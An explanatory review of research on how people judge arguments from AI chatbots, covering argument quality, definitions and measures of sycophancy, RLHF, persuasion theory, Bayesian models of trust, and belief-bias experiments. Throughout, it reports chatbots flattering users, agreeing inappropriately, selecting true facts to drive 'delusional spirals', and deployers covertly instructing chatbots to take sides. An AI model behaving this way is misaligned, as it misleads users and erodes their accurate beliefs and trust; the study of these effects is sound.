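# How people judge arguments made by AI chatbots: quality, agreement and persuasion

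## What it means to judge an argument from a chatbot

People ask AI chatbots many questions that have no agreed answer, such as how to vote or who was in the wrong in a family quarrel. Hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots each week, as Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) note in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, and some of those conversations are about politics. The chatbot often replies with an argument, meaning a conclusion with reasons for it. Psychologists, political scientists and computer scientists have been studying how people judge such arguments. Their results can look contradictory, in good part because "judge" covers several different things.

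Suppose a user tells an assistant that a four-day working week should be standard and asks what it thinks. The assistant calls this a thoughtful question, then writes five fluent paragraphs in favour, arguing that rested staff waste less time, that employers would find recruiting easier, and that people once thought the five-day week would be ruinous too. The user calls the answer excellent.

When a user calls a chatbot's case for a four-day week "excellent", the reasons it gives may be good. But the user may also like them because they support what the user already believed, because the prose is pleasant, or because the chatbot opened with a compliment. Or the user may assume that a machine has read everything and is unbiased. Nobody can tell from the word "excellent" which of these explains the praise, and the user probably can't either. Finding out requires comparing the user's judgment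 of the original with judgments of an equally good case against the four-day week, the same case without the compliment, the same text under a journalist's name, or a version in which someone has put an error into one of the reasons without saying so.

### Quality, ratings, belief, trust and accuracy

Argument quality is how well an argument's reasons support its conclusion, regardless of whether the judge likes the conclusion. Argumentation theorists call this standard cogency. *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* (2025) defines an argument as cogent if its premises are acceptable, relevant to the conclusion and sufficient to draw it. For example, someone might argue for a four-day work week because "one software firm went to four days and its revenue held up". This reason is believable and relevant, but far from sufficient, since the firm volunteered, its results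 may not apply to other kinds of work such as nursing, and its revenue might have held up anyway.

According to *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (2026), theorists also speak of rhetorical quality, which is whether an argument persuades its audience, and dialectical quality, which is whether it helps to settle the disagreement. Dialectical quality includes answering the obvious objections, so a case for the four-day week that never mentions hospitals does badly on it. An argument can be very persuasive and still be bad in the sense above.

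Perceived quality is how good a person says an argument is, usually on a rating scale. It may follow argument quality, but it may also rise when the assistant adds headings and a confident first line without changing the reasons. It may also depend on the person's prior belief, which is what they thought about the claim before they saw the argument. The belief-consistency effect is the tendency to rate an argument higher when its conclusion matches one's prior belief.

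Belief change is the difference between what a person says they believe before an argument and after it. If our user rated their support for the four-day week at 85 out of 100 beforehand and still rates it at 85, the "excellent" argument did not change their support. Another user might start at 85, ask for the case against, find it irritating, rate it 3 out of 7, and still lower their support to 70. Experimenters also like to have a control group, because people's answers can change between the two measurements even without an argument. Hackenburg and colleagues had their control group chat with ChatGPT about something non-political. Asking people how persuasive a chatbot was cannot replace measuring belief change. In *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (2025), participants called the chatbot that shared their view more persuasive, but their opinions changed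 in a different pattern.

Trust is a judgment about the source. *When the source is a bot* (Dabran-Zivan, Klein-Avraham and Baram-Tsabari, 2026) defines trust in AI as a willingness to accept vulnerability because one expects the system to be benevolent, honest and functional. Someone who got good help from an assistant with a tax form may accept its argument about labour economics without reading it closely, but people who distrust chatbots on principle may still accept that a particular argument is sound.

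Accuracy of judgement is whether a person ends up closer to the truth, or better able to tell a sound argument from an unsound one. Measuring it requires questions with correct answers. "Should a four-day week be standard?" has no such answer because it is partly a question of values, but it involves factual questions that do, such as whether output fell in a particular trial or whether a study the assistant cites exists. If a user correctly believes that output held steady in a trial, and the assistant makes a polished argument based on an invented figure, the user may rate the argument highly, trust it and adopt a false belief. A poor argument for a true claim can also leave someone with a correct belief but no better at recognising poor arguments. Participants in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) rated AI advisers more reliable than human ones,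 but those ratings alone don't show whether the AI advice was more reliable.

### Sycophancy, stance and tone

Sycophancy is an AI system's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user beyond what the facts or merits warrant. Agreeing with a correct claim is not sycophancy, so Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, count only inappropriate agreement, where the context called for correction, qualification or resistance.

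Li, Barry and colleagues (2026), in *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, turn this into a rule with three conditions. The user must give a cue, such as an opinion or a flattering self-description. The reply must shift towards that cue, and the shift must reduce the reply's accuracy, scrutiny or completeness. The four-day-week answer clearly meets the first condition. Whether it meets the other two depends on what the assistant would have written for someone who gave no opinion, including whether it would have mentioned the hospitals.

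*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) also uses a neutral prompt to separate sycophancy from ignorance, analysing only cases where the model answers correctly under that prompt. Matters of opinion have no right answer to check, so one proposal is to ask whether the model moved towards the user's view more than a rational reasoner would on the same evidence. It is hard to agree on what a rational reasoner would do.

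The behaviours that go under the name are quite different from one another:

- The assistant agrees with a stated opinion. It favours the four-day week for this user and would have opposed it for a user who opposed it.
- It drops a correct answer under pushback. It gives the right date for a law, the user asks "are you sure?", and it apologises and gives a wrong one.
- It praises the user's work. A thin op-ed on working hours becomes "remarkably nuanced".
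- It affirms the user's conduct. The user has stopped turning up on Fridays without telling anyone, and the assistant admires their boundaries.
- It accepts the user's framing. Asked why employers won't admit that four days is better, it explains the psychology of employers and leaves the premise alone.

Social sycophancy is excessive affirmation of a user's actions, perspective or self-image. Researchers have studied it less than agreement with factual claims. In *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) sorted 70 papers by whether the behaviour concerned the user's positions or the user as a person, and by whether it was explicit or implicit. Forty-four papers covered openly giving in to the user on checkable claims, twelve covered explicit praise of the user's traits or work, and one covered the subtler behaviour of lowering standards to protect the user's sense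 of competence.

A model can do well on tests of one kind of sycophancy and badly on tests of another. Ye and colleagues point out that Gemini ranked as the most sycophantic model on one benchmark, which tests whether models give in to factual rebuttals, and as the least sycophantic on another, which is built around personal advice. A claim that a model is sycophantic therefore means little unless the reader knows which behaviour was tested.

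Praise is especially hard to measure because how much is fair depends on who receives it. A small child who works out 5 + 5 has earned a "great job", but a mathematics professor hasn't. *Sycophantic Praise* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2026) accounts for this with a formula. Let *V* be the quality of what the user contributed and *E* the quality one would expect from that user, both on a scale from 0 to 1. Warranted praise *W* rises with *V* − *E* along an S-shaped curve, so it levels off when a contribution far exceeds expectations. If *P* is the praise in the reply, the excess is max(0, *P* − *W*), so too little praise never counts as sycophancy. The researchers compute this separately for praise of the person, the process and the outcome, then add the results with weights. The weights and the curve come from human judgements of what is excessive, and the researchers acknowledge that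 the measure is only as universal as those judgements. Worryingly for arguments, excess praise appeared in 41.9% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's replies to moral reasoning, against 1.3% of its replies to economics questions from a standard test.

An assistant's stance is the position it takes, while its tone is how warmly, gently or confidently it speaks. It can disagree warmly, as in "I see why a long weekend appeals, but I think the case is weaker than it looks", or agree without warmth, as in "Correct. Four days should be standard". Li and colleagues hold that politeness and empathy alone never make a reply sycophantic. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) varied stance while holding tone fixed by giving agreeing, neutral and challenging assistants identical instructions on style.

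Tone and stance are hard to separate when an assistant softens a criticism so much that the user never notices it, because the tone has in effect changed the stance. Ye and colleagues surveyed 106 experts, and 94.3% thought sycophancy was a significant problem in current systems, but the experts were divided on whether softened feedback and avoided criticism count as sycophancy.

### Why users' judgements shape the assistant

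Developers train assistants partly on people's opinions of the assistants' answers, a method known as reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. In the basic version, a person sees two answers to the same request and picks the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns from many such choices to predict which answers people will prefer. The developer then adjusts the assistant to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The person choosing may be a paid worker who imagines having written the request, or a member of the public voting on a website, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined datasets of both kinds. Nothing in the procedure checks why someone preferred an answer, so an assistant can learn to tell people they are right if raters like hearing it, just as it can learn to give sound reasons. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) traces the problem to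 the preferences themselves, which training can then magnify, though Bhattacharjee and colleagues found only a weak and uneven lean towards agreement in real ratings.

### Careful reading and shortcuts

*The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion* (Petty and Cacioppo, 1986) describes two routes by which a message can change an attitude. People on the central route think about the merits of the arguments, while people on the peripheral route rely on a simple cue, such as an attractive speaker. Petty and Cacioppo call careful thinking about the arguments "elaboration", and people do more or less of it depending on their motivation and ability. For example, someone whose employer is about to decide on a four-day week has a reason to read a chatbot's argument about it closely, while someone who is half asleep may judge the answer by its length.

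*Central and Peripheral Routes to Advertising Effectiveness* (Petty, Cacioppo and Schumann, 1983) found that the strength of an advertisement's arguments mattered more to readers with a stake in the product, while the fame of its endorsers mattered more to readers without one. The theory also predicts that attitudes formed by weighing the arguments (the central route) last longer and better resist later counterarguments.

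People can read an argument carefully and still judge it unfairly. Petty and Cacioppo allow for biased elaboration, in which a person thinks hard about a message but their initial attitude steers the thinking. A supporter of the four-day week might check the case against it line by line for flaws but not do the same with the case in favour. So a belief-consistency effect doesn't prove that people skimmed the arguments.

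The model's weak spot is its definition of argument quality. Petty and Cacioppo defined strong arguments as those that produce mostly favourable thoughts when people think about them. The communication scholar Daniel O'Keefe objected that this makes "strong arguments persuade careful readers" true by definition. To avoid this circularity, *A Normative And Empirical Approach To Petty And Cacioppo's 'Strong' And 'Weak' Arguments* (2002) applied independent test questions to the 18 arguments from the original research, all in favour of a compulsory final exam at universities. The questions included whether there was reason to doubt the claimed effect and whether something else could explain it. About 25% of the answers counted against the weak arguments and 3% against the strong ones, so the original labels were roughly right.

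The same analysis separated how likely a promised benefit is from how desirable it is. Participants in an earlier study had noticed differences only in desirability. This seems to be because desirability is easier to judge. Anyone can see that a free Friday would be nice, but working out whether output would hold up takes effort.

One shortcut for judging an argument is source credibility, the degree to which people take a source to be expert and honest. Researchers have studied its effects on persuasion since at least *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness* (Hovland and Weiss, 1951). The shortcut is often sensible, because most of us can't check a claim about, say, labour productivity ourselves and have to rely on someone who can. With a chatbot, it is unclear whether the source is the company, the model, or whichever web pages the answer draws on.

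When judging a chatbot's argument, people may rely on what Sundar (2008), in *The MAIN Model*, named the machine heuristic, the assumption that if a machine did something, the result must be objective and free of ideology. Sundar used it to explain why readers had rated identical news stories higher when they thought a computer, rather than a news editor, had selected them. People differ in how strongly they hold this assumption, and *Machine heuristic* (2024) offers a seven-item scale to measure it. Dabran-Zivan and colleagues observed it in 2023, when many of the 30 adults they interviewed assumed that Bing's chatbot was inherently correct. But thinking of the source as a machine can also lower trust when a person wants human judgement.

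### How a chatbot differs from a human opponent

The most obvious difference between chatbots and people is speed. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, elite competitive debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI systems produced 294 words almost at once, leaving room for many more facts. A standard measure of this is claim density, the number of fact-checkable claims in a message or conversation, which includes false claims as well as true ones. Producing more text in less time seems to matter a good deal, since the AI systems lost their advantage over coached debaters when the researchers limited them to human speed and length.

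A chatbot can also tailor its argument to the user by addressing the exact reason they gave, which the writer of a leaflet has to guess. *Just the Facts* (2026) found that people who had revised a conspiracy belief after talking to an AI mostly credited tailored facts, evidence and logic. But the same knowledge of the user also makes it easier for a chatbot to agree with them. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a matching user profile just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about seven percentage points across 14 models.

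A listener can discount a colleague's argument for the four-day week because the colleague presumably wants Fridays off. A chatbot has no such personal stake. Vennemeyer and colleagues note that users generally don't see a chatbot's praise as strategic, and they may see its arguments the same way. Yet whoever deploys a chatbot can instruct it to take a side and not disclose that it is doing so. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) gave people a chatbot with instructions like these. Labeling it as AI made no meaningful difference to how much it shifted their views, but showing them the instructions cut the effect roughly in half.

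## Formal models: when agreement is a reason to trust an argument

Suppose a user is 80% sure that output held steady in a particular trial of the four-day week. They tell an assistant so, and it agrees. How much surer they should now be depends on how often the assistant would have agreed if they had been wrong. Bayes' rule, the standard rule in probability theory for revising a belief on new evidence, turns this into arithmetic. In its odds form the rule is:

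*odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio*

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. A user who is 80% confident that output held has odds of 4 to 1. If the assistant is honest and right 80% of the time on questions like this, it will say "output held" with probability 0.8 if output did hold and 0.2 if it didn't. Its agreement therefore has a likelihood ratio of 4, which raises the user's odds to 16 to 1, or about 94%. Disagreement would have had a likelihood ratio of 1/4 and lowered the user's confidence to 50%.

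Now suppose that the assistant agrees with whatever the user said three times in four, and answers honestly otherwise. It will agree with probability 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.95 if the user is right, and 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.80 if the user is wrong. The ratio is only about 1.19, so agreement should raise the user's belief only slightly, to about 83%. Disagreement is as informative as before, because this assistant disagrees only when it is answering honestly. It disagrees with probability 0.05 if the user is right and 0.20 if the user is wrong, so the ratio is still 1/4 and belief should still fall to 50%.

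It would take about eight agreements from this assistant to match one from the honest assistant. Even this estimate assumes the eight answers are independent, but answers from one model to nearly the same question surely aren't.

### The force of a reason

Assistants usually give reasons as well as verdicts, and the same rule applies to the reasons. Suppose the assistant points out that the firms in the trial kept the four-day week afterwards. If firms are twice as likely to keep it when output held as when it fell, this reason doubles the odds that output held, and the user's confidence should rise from 80% to 89%.

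*A Normative Theory of Argument Strength* (Hahn and Oaksford, 2006) builds a general account of arguments on this idea. It separates how convinced a person is after hearing an argument from how much the argument changed their belief, which it calls the argument's force. A believer who hears "God exists, because God exists" will be fully convinced of the conclusion, but was just as convinced before. The argument is deductively valid but terrible, because it changes nobody's belief. The account also explains why arguments of the same form can differ so much in strength. "This drug is safe, because no toxic effects turned up" is a decent argument if the tests would have caught such effects. "Ghosts exist, because nobody has proved that they don't" is a bad one, because nobody has a test that would reliably show whether ghosts exist. *The rationality of informal argumentation* (Hahn and Oaksford,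 2007) applies the theory to a wider range of textbook fallacies.

People don't have such exact numbers in mind, but Hahn and Oaksford reply that a coarse scale will often do, with perhaps five steps from "very unlikely" to "almost certain". That seems right for the four-day-week example, where the difference between an honest assistant and a flattering one is large enough to remain after any reasonable rounding.

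### Learning about the assistant from what it says

Users rarely know how reliable an assistant is. Suppose a user who is right 80% of the time thinks the assistant is equally likely to be accurate, meaning also right 80% of the time, or guessing at random. An accurate assistant will agree with the user when both are right (0.8 × 0.8) or both are wrong (0.2 × 0.2), a total probability of 0.68. A guessing assistant will agree half the time. Agreement therefore raises the probability that the assistant is accurate from 50% to about 58%, while disagreement lowers it to about 39%.

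People with good grounds for a belief should expect reliable sources to share it more often than unreliable ones do. It can therefore be rational for them to rate a source higher because it agrees with them. For example, most people would trust a stranger less after hearing the stranger say that the Earth is flat.

*The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* (Collins, Hahn and colleagues, 2018) compares two models of this kind. In the model of the philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann, an unreliable source is one whose reports have no connection with the truth, like someone who answers by flipping a coin. Erik Olsson and Staffan Angere's model also allows for sources whose reports are evidence against what they say, such as a used-car dealer whose praise for one car is a reason to buy the other. Both models imply that surprising claims should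 lower trust in whoever makes them. People do seem to judge sources this way. In the paper's experiments, participants revised their view of a source according to how expected its claim was.

The table gives the belief that each kind of assistant justifies, for a user who starts at 80%.

| The assistant | If it agrees | If it disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| Honest and right 80% of the time | 94% | 50% |
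| Agrees regardless three times in four, otherwise honest | 83% | 50% |
| Equally likely to be accurate or a coin-flipper | 88% | 68% |
| Wrong 80% of the time | 50% | 94% |

With a chatbot that knows the user's opinion, however, the main worry is flattery rather than random error. Suppose the user thinks the assistant is equally likely to be the honest one or the flatterer. The flatterer agrees 92% of the time and the honest assistant 68%, so agreement lowers the chance that the assistant is the honest one from 50% to 42.5%, while disagreement raises it to 80%. Users should therefore trust an assistant a little more after it agrees if they are worried about mistakes, but a little less if they are worried about flattery.

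### Is it a bias to prefer arguments you agree with?

*The Influence of Prior Beliefs on Scientific Judgments of Evidence Quality* (Koehler, 1993) found that advanced graduate students in the sciences, and practising scientists on opposite sides of a controversy, judged research reports to be of higher quality when the reports agreed with their existing beliefs. They showed this belief-consistency effect despite being trained to avoid it. Psychologists have often called such effects biased, but the arithmetic above suggests that they need not be.

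Gerber and Green (1999), in *Misperceptions About Perceptual Bias*, make the case with an office example. You have reviewed an employee's work, spoken to a dozen co-workers and concluded that he isn't doing a good job. Then another co-worker tells you that he is very capable. It is reasonable to find this last report unconvincing. You had no reason beforehand to think this co-worker a worse judge than the others, but it is now much more likely that the co-worker is mistaken, or saw the employee on a good day, than that everyone else was wrong.

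What good sense doesn't permit is ignoring it. Gerber and Green treat a belief as a best guess *μ* with variance σ₀² (the more uncertain the guess, the larger the variance), and new evidence as a reading *x* with variance σ₁². The new best guess is

*μ* + (*x* − *μ*) × σ₀² / (σ₀² + σ₁²)

The fraction at the end always lies between 0 and 1, so the belief moves part of the way towards the evidence, even when the person finds the evidence weak. People who start on opposite sides and see the same evidence may rate it very differently, but except in special circumstances their beliefs shouldn't move further apart.

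The four-day-week example shows the same pattern. Suppose a second user is only 20% sure that output held, and an assistant that could be either accurate or a coin-flipper tells both users that it did. The first user now thinks there is a 58% chance that the assistant is accurate, and the second user thinks 39%. The first user's belief that output held should rise from 80% to 88% and the second user's from 20% to 32%, but the likelihood ratio is about 1.9 for both. This fits Hahn and Oaksford's constraint that people with different starting beliefs should still agree about the relative strength of arguments, unless they also disagree about the reasons themselves. The Bayesian defence therefore works better for users' opinions of the assistant than for the weight they give to its argument.

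The gap in trust does affect how much weight each user should give the assistant's next claim. If that claim is about something unrelated, it should carry a ratio of about 2.1 for the user the assistant agreed with and 1.6 for the other. An assistant can therefore gain later influence over someone by agreeing with them first, even if neither user reasons badly.

The best-known evidence that people's views move apart is a 1979 experiment by Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper. Supporters and opponents of the death penalty read the same mixed evidence on whether it deters murder, and both groups reported that their views had hardened. But as Gerber and Green point out, the researchers asked people whether their views had changed instead of measuring those views before and after. Some later studies that measured views before and after found no polarisation, though a few others found it. Gerber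 and Green also allow that rational people could diverge because they care about different things, such as deterrence and wrongful executions, or because they find different parts of a mixed body of evidence more precise.

Gerber and Green's defence has a gap, though, because they count evidence as unconvincing when it supports a conclusion the reader thinks is false. A surprising result is a fair reason to suspect a hidden flaw in a study. But when the whole argument is on the page, the reader has much less to infer, and marking down the argument's quality because of its conclusion is a mistake.

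In *Disagreement, Dogmatism, and Belief Polarization*, the philosopher Kelly distinguishes two ways of rejecting an unwelcome argument. A dogmatist reasons that the conclusion is false, so the argument must contain a flaw, and doesn't look for it. Someone else also suspects a flaw, reads the argument more closely for that reason, and finds one. Kelly defends the second person. If a sceptic about the four-day week examines the main trial a chatbot cites and discovers that all the firms volunteered, that is a real weakness, even if the sceptic only looked for it because they disagreed with the conclusion.

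According to Kelly, people in the polarisation experiments behaved more like the second person, though they scrutinised unwelcome evidence more closely, as in Petty and Cacioppo's biased elaboration. People also look harder for other explanations of unwelcome facts, and each plausible alternative they find weakens the support for the unwelcome conclusion. Kelly doesn't think this is obviously unreasonable, since scientists also spend more effort on anomalies than on results their theories already explain.

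But Kelly rejects Lord, Ross and Lepper's defence that people with well-founded beliefs may justifiably give more credence to studies that agree with them. If two equally reliable authorities contradict each other, and you believe the first one you meet and then discount the other, your final opinion depends on which you met first. Bayes' rule avoids this, because multiplying odds gives the same answer in any order. If two assistants of unknown quality contradict each other on the trial, our user should end up back at 80%, whichever spoke first.

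Kelly adds that people who learn about these habits should correct for them by becoming less confident in the beliefs that the habits have favoured. People who don't know about the habits can be reasonable and still be wrong. Suppose your only informant about a man named Leopold passes on everything bad about him and withholds everything good. You can reasonably think badly of Leopold until you find out that the informant is doing this. A sycophantic assistant can filter evidence in much the same way, but it selects evidence that supports what the user already thinks.

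### Two models of sycophancy and a rational user

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, analyze how such filtering affects a perfectly Bayesian user who doesn't know about it. The user has seen evidence *d*₀ and holds a belief *p*(*h* | *d*₀) in each possible hypothesis *h*. They tell the assistant one hypothesis, *h*\*, chosen with a probability equal to their belief in it. An unbiased assistant replies with data from the real world, and over many rounds the user converges on the hypothesis nearest the truth. A sycophantic assistant replies with data that would be expected if *h*\* were true. The user treats this data as new evidence about the world and applies Bayes' rule.

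Averaged across many users, belief doesn't change. Users' statements follow their beliefs and the data follow their statements, so overall the data look as those users expected. In the algebra, the sum over stated hypotheses cancels the denominator of Bayes' rule and leaves *p*(*h* | *d*₀), the belief they started with. But each individual user keeps receiving data that fit their own hypothesis and grows more confident in it. If a large group of users are all 80% sure that output held, and they keep asking, the group's average will stay at 80% while about four in five of them become nearly certain that it held and one in five nearly certain that it didn't, whatever happened in the trial.

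Batista and Griffiths tested the idea on 557 people with a version of psychologist Peter Wason's 1960 number puzzle. Participants saw the numbers 2-4-6 and tried to work out the rule behind them, which was that all three numbers must be even. Over three rounds with GPT-5.1, they stated a guess, said how confident they were and received another sequence. Someone who guessed "goes up by two" might get 8-10-12 from a chatbot told to confirm guesses, or 2-8-14 from one told to disconfirm them. One other version used even numbers from a random list, and another had no special instructions about which sequences to give.

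| Version of the chatbot | Found the rule | Average change in confidence (0–100 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Disconfirmed guesses | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Confirmed guesses | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 |

The ordinary chatbot did about as much harm as the one built to confirm guesses. The large contrast with random numbers came from an exploratory analysis, and the planned comparison of discovery rates between the confirming and disconfirming versions was not statistically significant. More people in the random condition left before giving a final confidence rating, but not nearly enough to explain a gap of more than 60 points. A fifth chatbot, told to praise participants' thinking but given no instructions on which sequences to choose, had a discovery rate of 11.8%, twice that of the ordinary one. This hints that the choice of examples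 did more damage than the flattery.

In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026), Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues simulate longer conversations with an assistant that is sycophantic only some of the time. In each round, the user states an opinion, with a probability equal to their current belief in it. The assistant privately draws two facts, each favouring the truth by odds of 3 to 2. When impartial, it reports one at random. When sycophantic, it makes whichever statement, true or false, would most strengthen the user's belief in the opinion they just gave, whatever that opinion is.

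The simulated users started at 50% confidence and talked for 100 rounds, and the researchers ran 10,000 conversations for each rate of sycophancy. They counted a "catastrophic delusional spiral" whenever a user reached 99% confidence in the false answer. This almost never happened with an impartial assistant. It was significantly more common when the assistant was sycophantic one time in ten. At full sycophancy, half the users spiraled, because whichever opinion they happened to voice first determined the outcome. An assistant that made things up at random also caused spirals, but fewer.

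Stopping the assistant from lying reduced spirals but did not eliminate them. A sycophantic assistant that could only report true facts still caused more spirals than an impartial one, because it could choose which fact to mention. For the same reason, a chatbot that cites a real source for every sentence about the four-day week can still mislead a supporter by leaving out the hospital that gave it up.

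### How much depends on the user not knowing

Batista and Griffiths's result depends entirely on users not knowing that the assistant picked its examples to fit *h*\*. If they knew, they would see that those examples were equally likely whatever the truth was, so the likelihood ratio would be 1 and their confidence wouldn't change. In the worked example, too, a user who knows the rate of sycophancy rightly moves to 83%, while a user who mistakes the sycophantic assistant for an honest one moves to 94%.

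Chandra and colleagues also model users who know that the assistant may be sycophantic but not how much. These users start out treating every rate of sycophancy as equally likely, and learn about the assistant and the claim together. They spiral far less often than unsuspecting users, but still more often than they would with an impartial assistant when the true rate is between 10% and 50%. Above 50% the risk falls, because the assistant agrees so constantly that users can tell it is sycophantic. The truthful sycophant misleads these informed users more than the lying one does, probably because true statements selected to please the user look more like impartial reporting.

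The remaining risk is small. If users correctly understand what the assistant might be like, and start at 50%, their chance of ever reaching 99% confidence in a falsehood is at most 1 in 99, averaged over the rates of sycophancy they thought possible. This follows from Bayes' rule, under which misleading evidence can't be both strong and common. For users who suspect nothing, the chance can be as high as one in two, so most of the danger in this model comes from not knowing that the assistant might be sycophantic. Chandra and colleagues reply that small risks matter at this scale, and quote OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, who said that 0.1% of a billion users is a million people.

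Real users may be closer to the unsuspecting kind. Batista and Griffiths cite experiments in which people trusted sycophantic assistants more and rated them as less biased. Suspicion doesn't always help. Chandra and colleagues describe two men, Eugene Torres and Allan Brooks, who came to suspect that their chatbots were flattering them but continued to spiral.

Chandra and colleagues also say that their ideal reasoner sets an upper limit on how well humans can resist sycophancy. This seems doubtful, because someone who ignores chatbots can't spiral at all, even if ignoring them is irrational. Most people can also ask a colleague or look up the trial, while the simulated users get evidence only from the assistant.

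### Following belief through a conversation

In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 argue against participants' views on claims such as "Social media are making people stupid", and asked participants to rate their belief from 0 to 100 after each of its messages. The participants fell into two groups. The beliefs of 44 people barely moved, while those of the other 40 moved about eleven times as far on average, mostly early on, and then drifted part of the way back.

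The drift is hard to explain in purely Bayesian terms, because people who could foresee moving back should have moved less in the first place. But it may partly be an artefact, since sorting people by how far they moved will pick out some whose early answers overshot by chance.

Moore and colleagues then built a simulated listener around a Bayesian network, which is a set of linked beliefs, each with a probability. For example, the belief that short videos reduce attention span supports the belief that social media make people stupid. A language model splits each message into claims and marks which beliefs they are relevant to. The program then adjusts the probabilities of those beliefs, and a language model writes the listener's reply. Another language model scored how human the resulting conversations seemed, out of 100. The simulated listener got 81, real people got 80, and an ordinary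 language model playing the listener got 65.

Unlike the simpler models, the network accounts for how an argument can change a belief by changing other beliefs that support it. A user might accept a chatbot's point about tired staff and only then become surer about output. But asking a language model whether the network seems human is a weak test of whether it updates as people do. The network also weights claims by their style, giving each simulated listener a fixed susceptibility to logic, emotion or authority. As Moore and colleagues describe it, the listener's trust in the chatbot is not one of the beliefs that the conversation can revise. In the experiment, GPT-5 always argued against the participant's side, so the results can't show how beliefs change when an assistant keeps agreeing.

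## Experiments in which people rate arguments for and against their views

Bayes' rule can justify some preference for arguments people already agree with. Psychologists usually measure how strong this preference is by giving people two pieces of evidence that are as alike as possible, except that one supports their politics and the other challenges it. *At Least Bias is Bipartisan* (Ditto et al., 2018) calls this "matched" information. If people rate the supportive evidence higher, the most likely reason is its conclusion.

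### The death-penalty experiment

In the classic example, *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization* (1979), Lord, Ross and Lepper surveyed 151 Stanford undergraduates and picked 48 with strong, consistent views on capital punishment, half for it and half against. They then invented two studies for the students to read, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and the other finding that it doesn't.

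Guess and Coppock (2018), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, repeated the experiment and described its steps. Each student first saw a card with one study's result and said how much it had changed their mind. They then read about the study's method and what critics had said about it, and rated from −8 to 8 how well the researchers had conducted the study and how convincing it was. They wrote an essay explaining these answers, then did the same for the other study.

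In Guess and Coppock's materials, one study compared murder rates in ten pairs of neighbouring states, and critics complained that ten other pairs might have given the opposite result. The other study compared crime rates before and after states adopted the death penalty. Lord, Ross and Lepper varied which method went with which result, so a general dislike of one method can't explain their findings.

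The table gives the average ratings of how well each study was conducted, from the original experiment and from Guess and Coppock's 2014 replication with 118 people.

| | Supporters, 1979 | Opponents, 1979 | Supporters, 2014 | Opponents, 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study that found deterrence | 1.5 | −2.1 | 4.02 | −0.56 |
| Study that found the opposite | −1.6 | −0.3 | 0.78 | 2.25 |

People on both sides thought the study they agreed with was better. A replication 35 years later found the same result with online workers instead of Stanford students. The belief-consistency effect in ratings is therefore among the most secure findings in this field.

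### Did their beliefs move apart?

The experiment is better known for finding that, after reading the same mixed evidence, supporters of capital punishment said they had moved 1.5 points further in favour of it, and opponents said they had moved 1.7 points further against it. These shifts don't follow from the lopsided ratings, although Edwards and Smith (1996) called them a logical consequence. Someone can think a study is weak and still move slightly towards its conclusion, as in Gerber and Green's formula.

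Some of the 1979 data already suggested this. After seeing only the result cards, students on both sides said each study had moved them towards its finding. Opponents of capital punishment reported moving 0.4 points towards it after the result that supported deterrence. After reading about the method and the criticisms, they said the same study had moved them 0.9 points the other way, perhaps because the details gave them something to object to.

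These figures also come from the kind of self-report that Gerber and Green objected to. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) again found polarisation on capital punishment using such reports, but according to Guess and Coppock, no replication that compared measured views before and after has found it. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, are slightly less dismissive and describe genuine polarisation as "real but infrequent".

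Guess and Coppock mainly object that the original experiment had no control condition. Every student read one study on each side, so the experiment couldn't show what they would have thought after reading something else. Guess and Coppock therefore randomly assigned 686 people to different pairs of reports. Some read two reports that found deterrence, some read two that found the opposite, and others read one of each or a pair that included inconclusive reports.

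Reading two reports that the death penalty deters crime, rather than two that it does not, raised belief in deterrence by about one point on a seven-point scale, among both supporters and opponents of the death penalty. Support for the death penalty changed less, by about 0.7 points among supporters and 0.2 among opponents. The opinions of people who read one report on each side were not significantly more spread out afterwards than those of people who read two inconclusive reports.

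People can rate unwelcome evidence lower and still shift their views toward it, and that shift is the main thing ratings don't measure. Guess and Coppock acknowledge that their averages could hide a few people who held more firmly to their original views, and that calm summaries of research may affect people differently from an argument with an opponent.

### The Everyday Belief Bias Task

Most arguments that people meet don't come as research reports with criticisms attached. Deans-Browne and Singmann (2025), in *For Everyday Arguments Prior Beliefs Play a Larger Role on Perceived Quality*, used short political arguments of the kind found on social media. Their Everyday Belief Bias Task has two parts:

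1. Participants rate eight claims, such as "Cancel culture is bad for society", on a seven-point scale from extremely false to extremely true.
2. They read one argument about each claim, four in favour and four against, and rate its quality on a six-point scale from extremely bad to extremely good.

The good arguments summarise the best case for each side, mostly drawn from ProCon.org, a non-partisan website that sets out both sides of public controversies. The bad ones have weak evidence and a fallacy, such as restating the claim or citing how many people agree with it.

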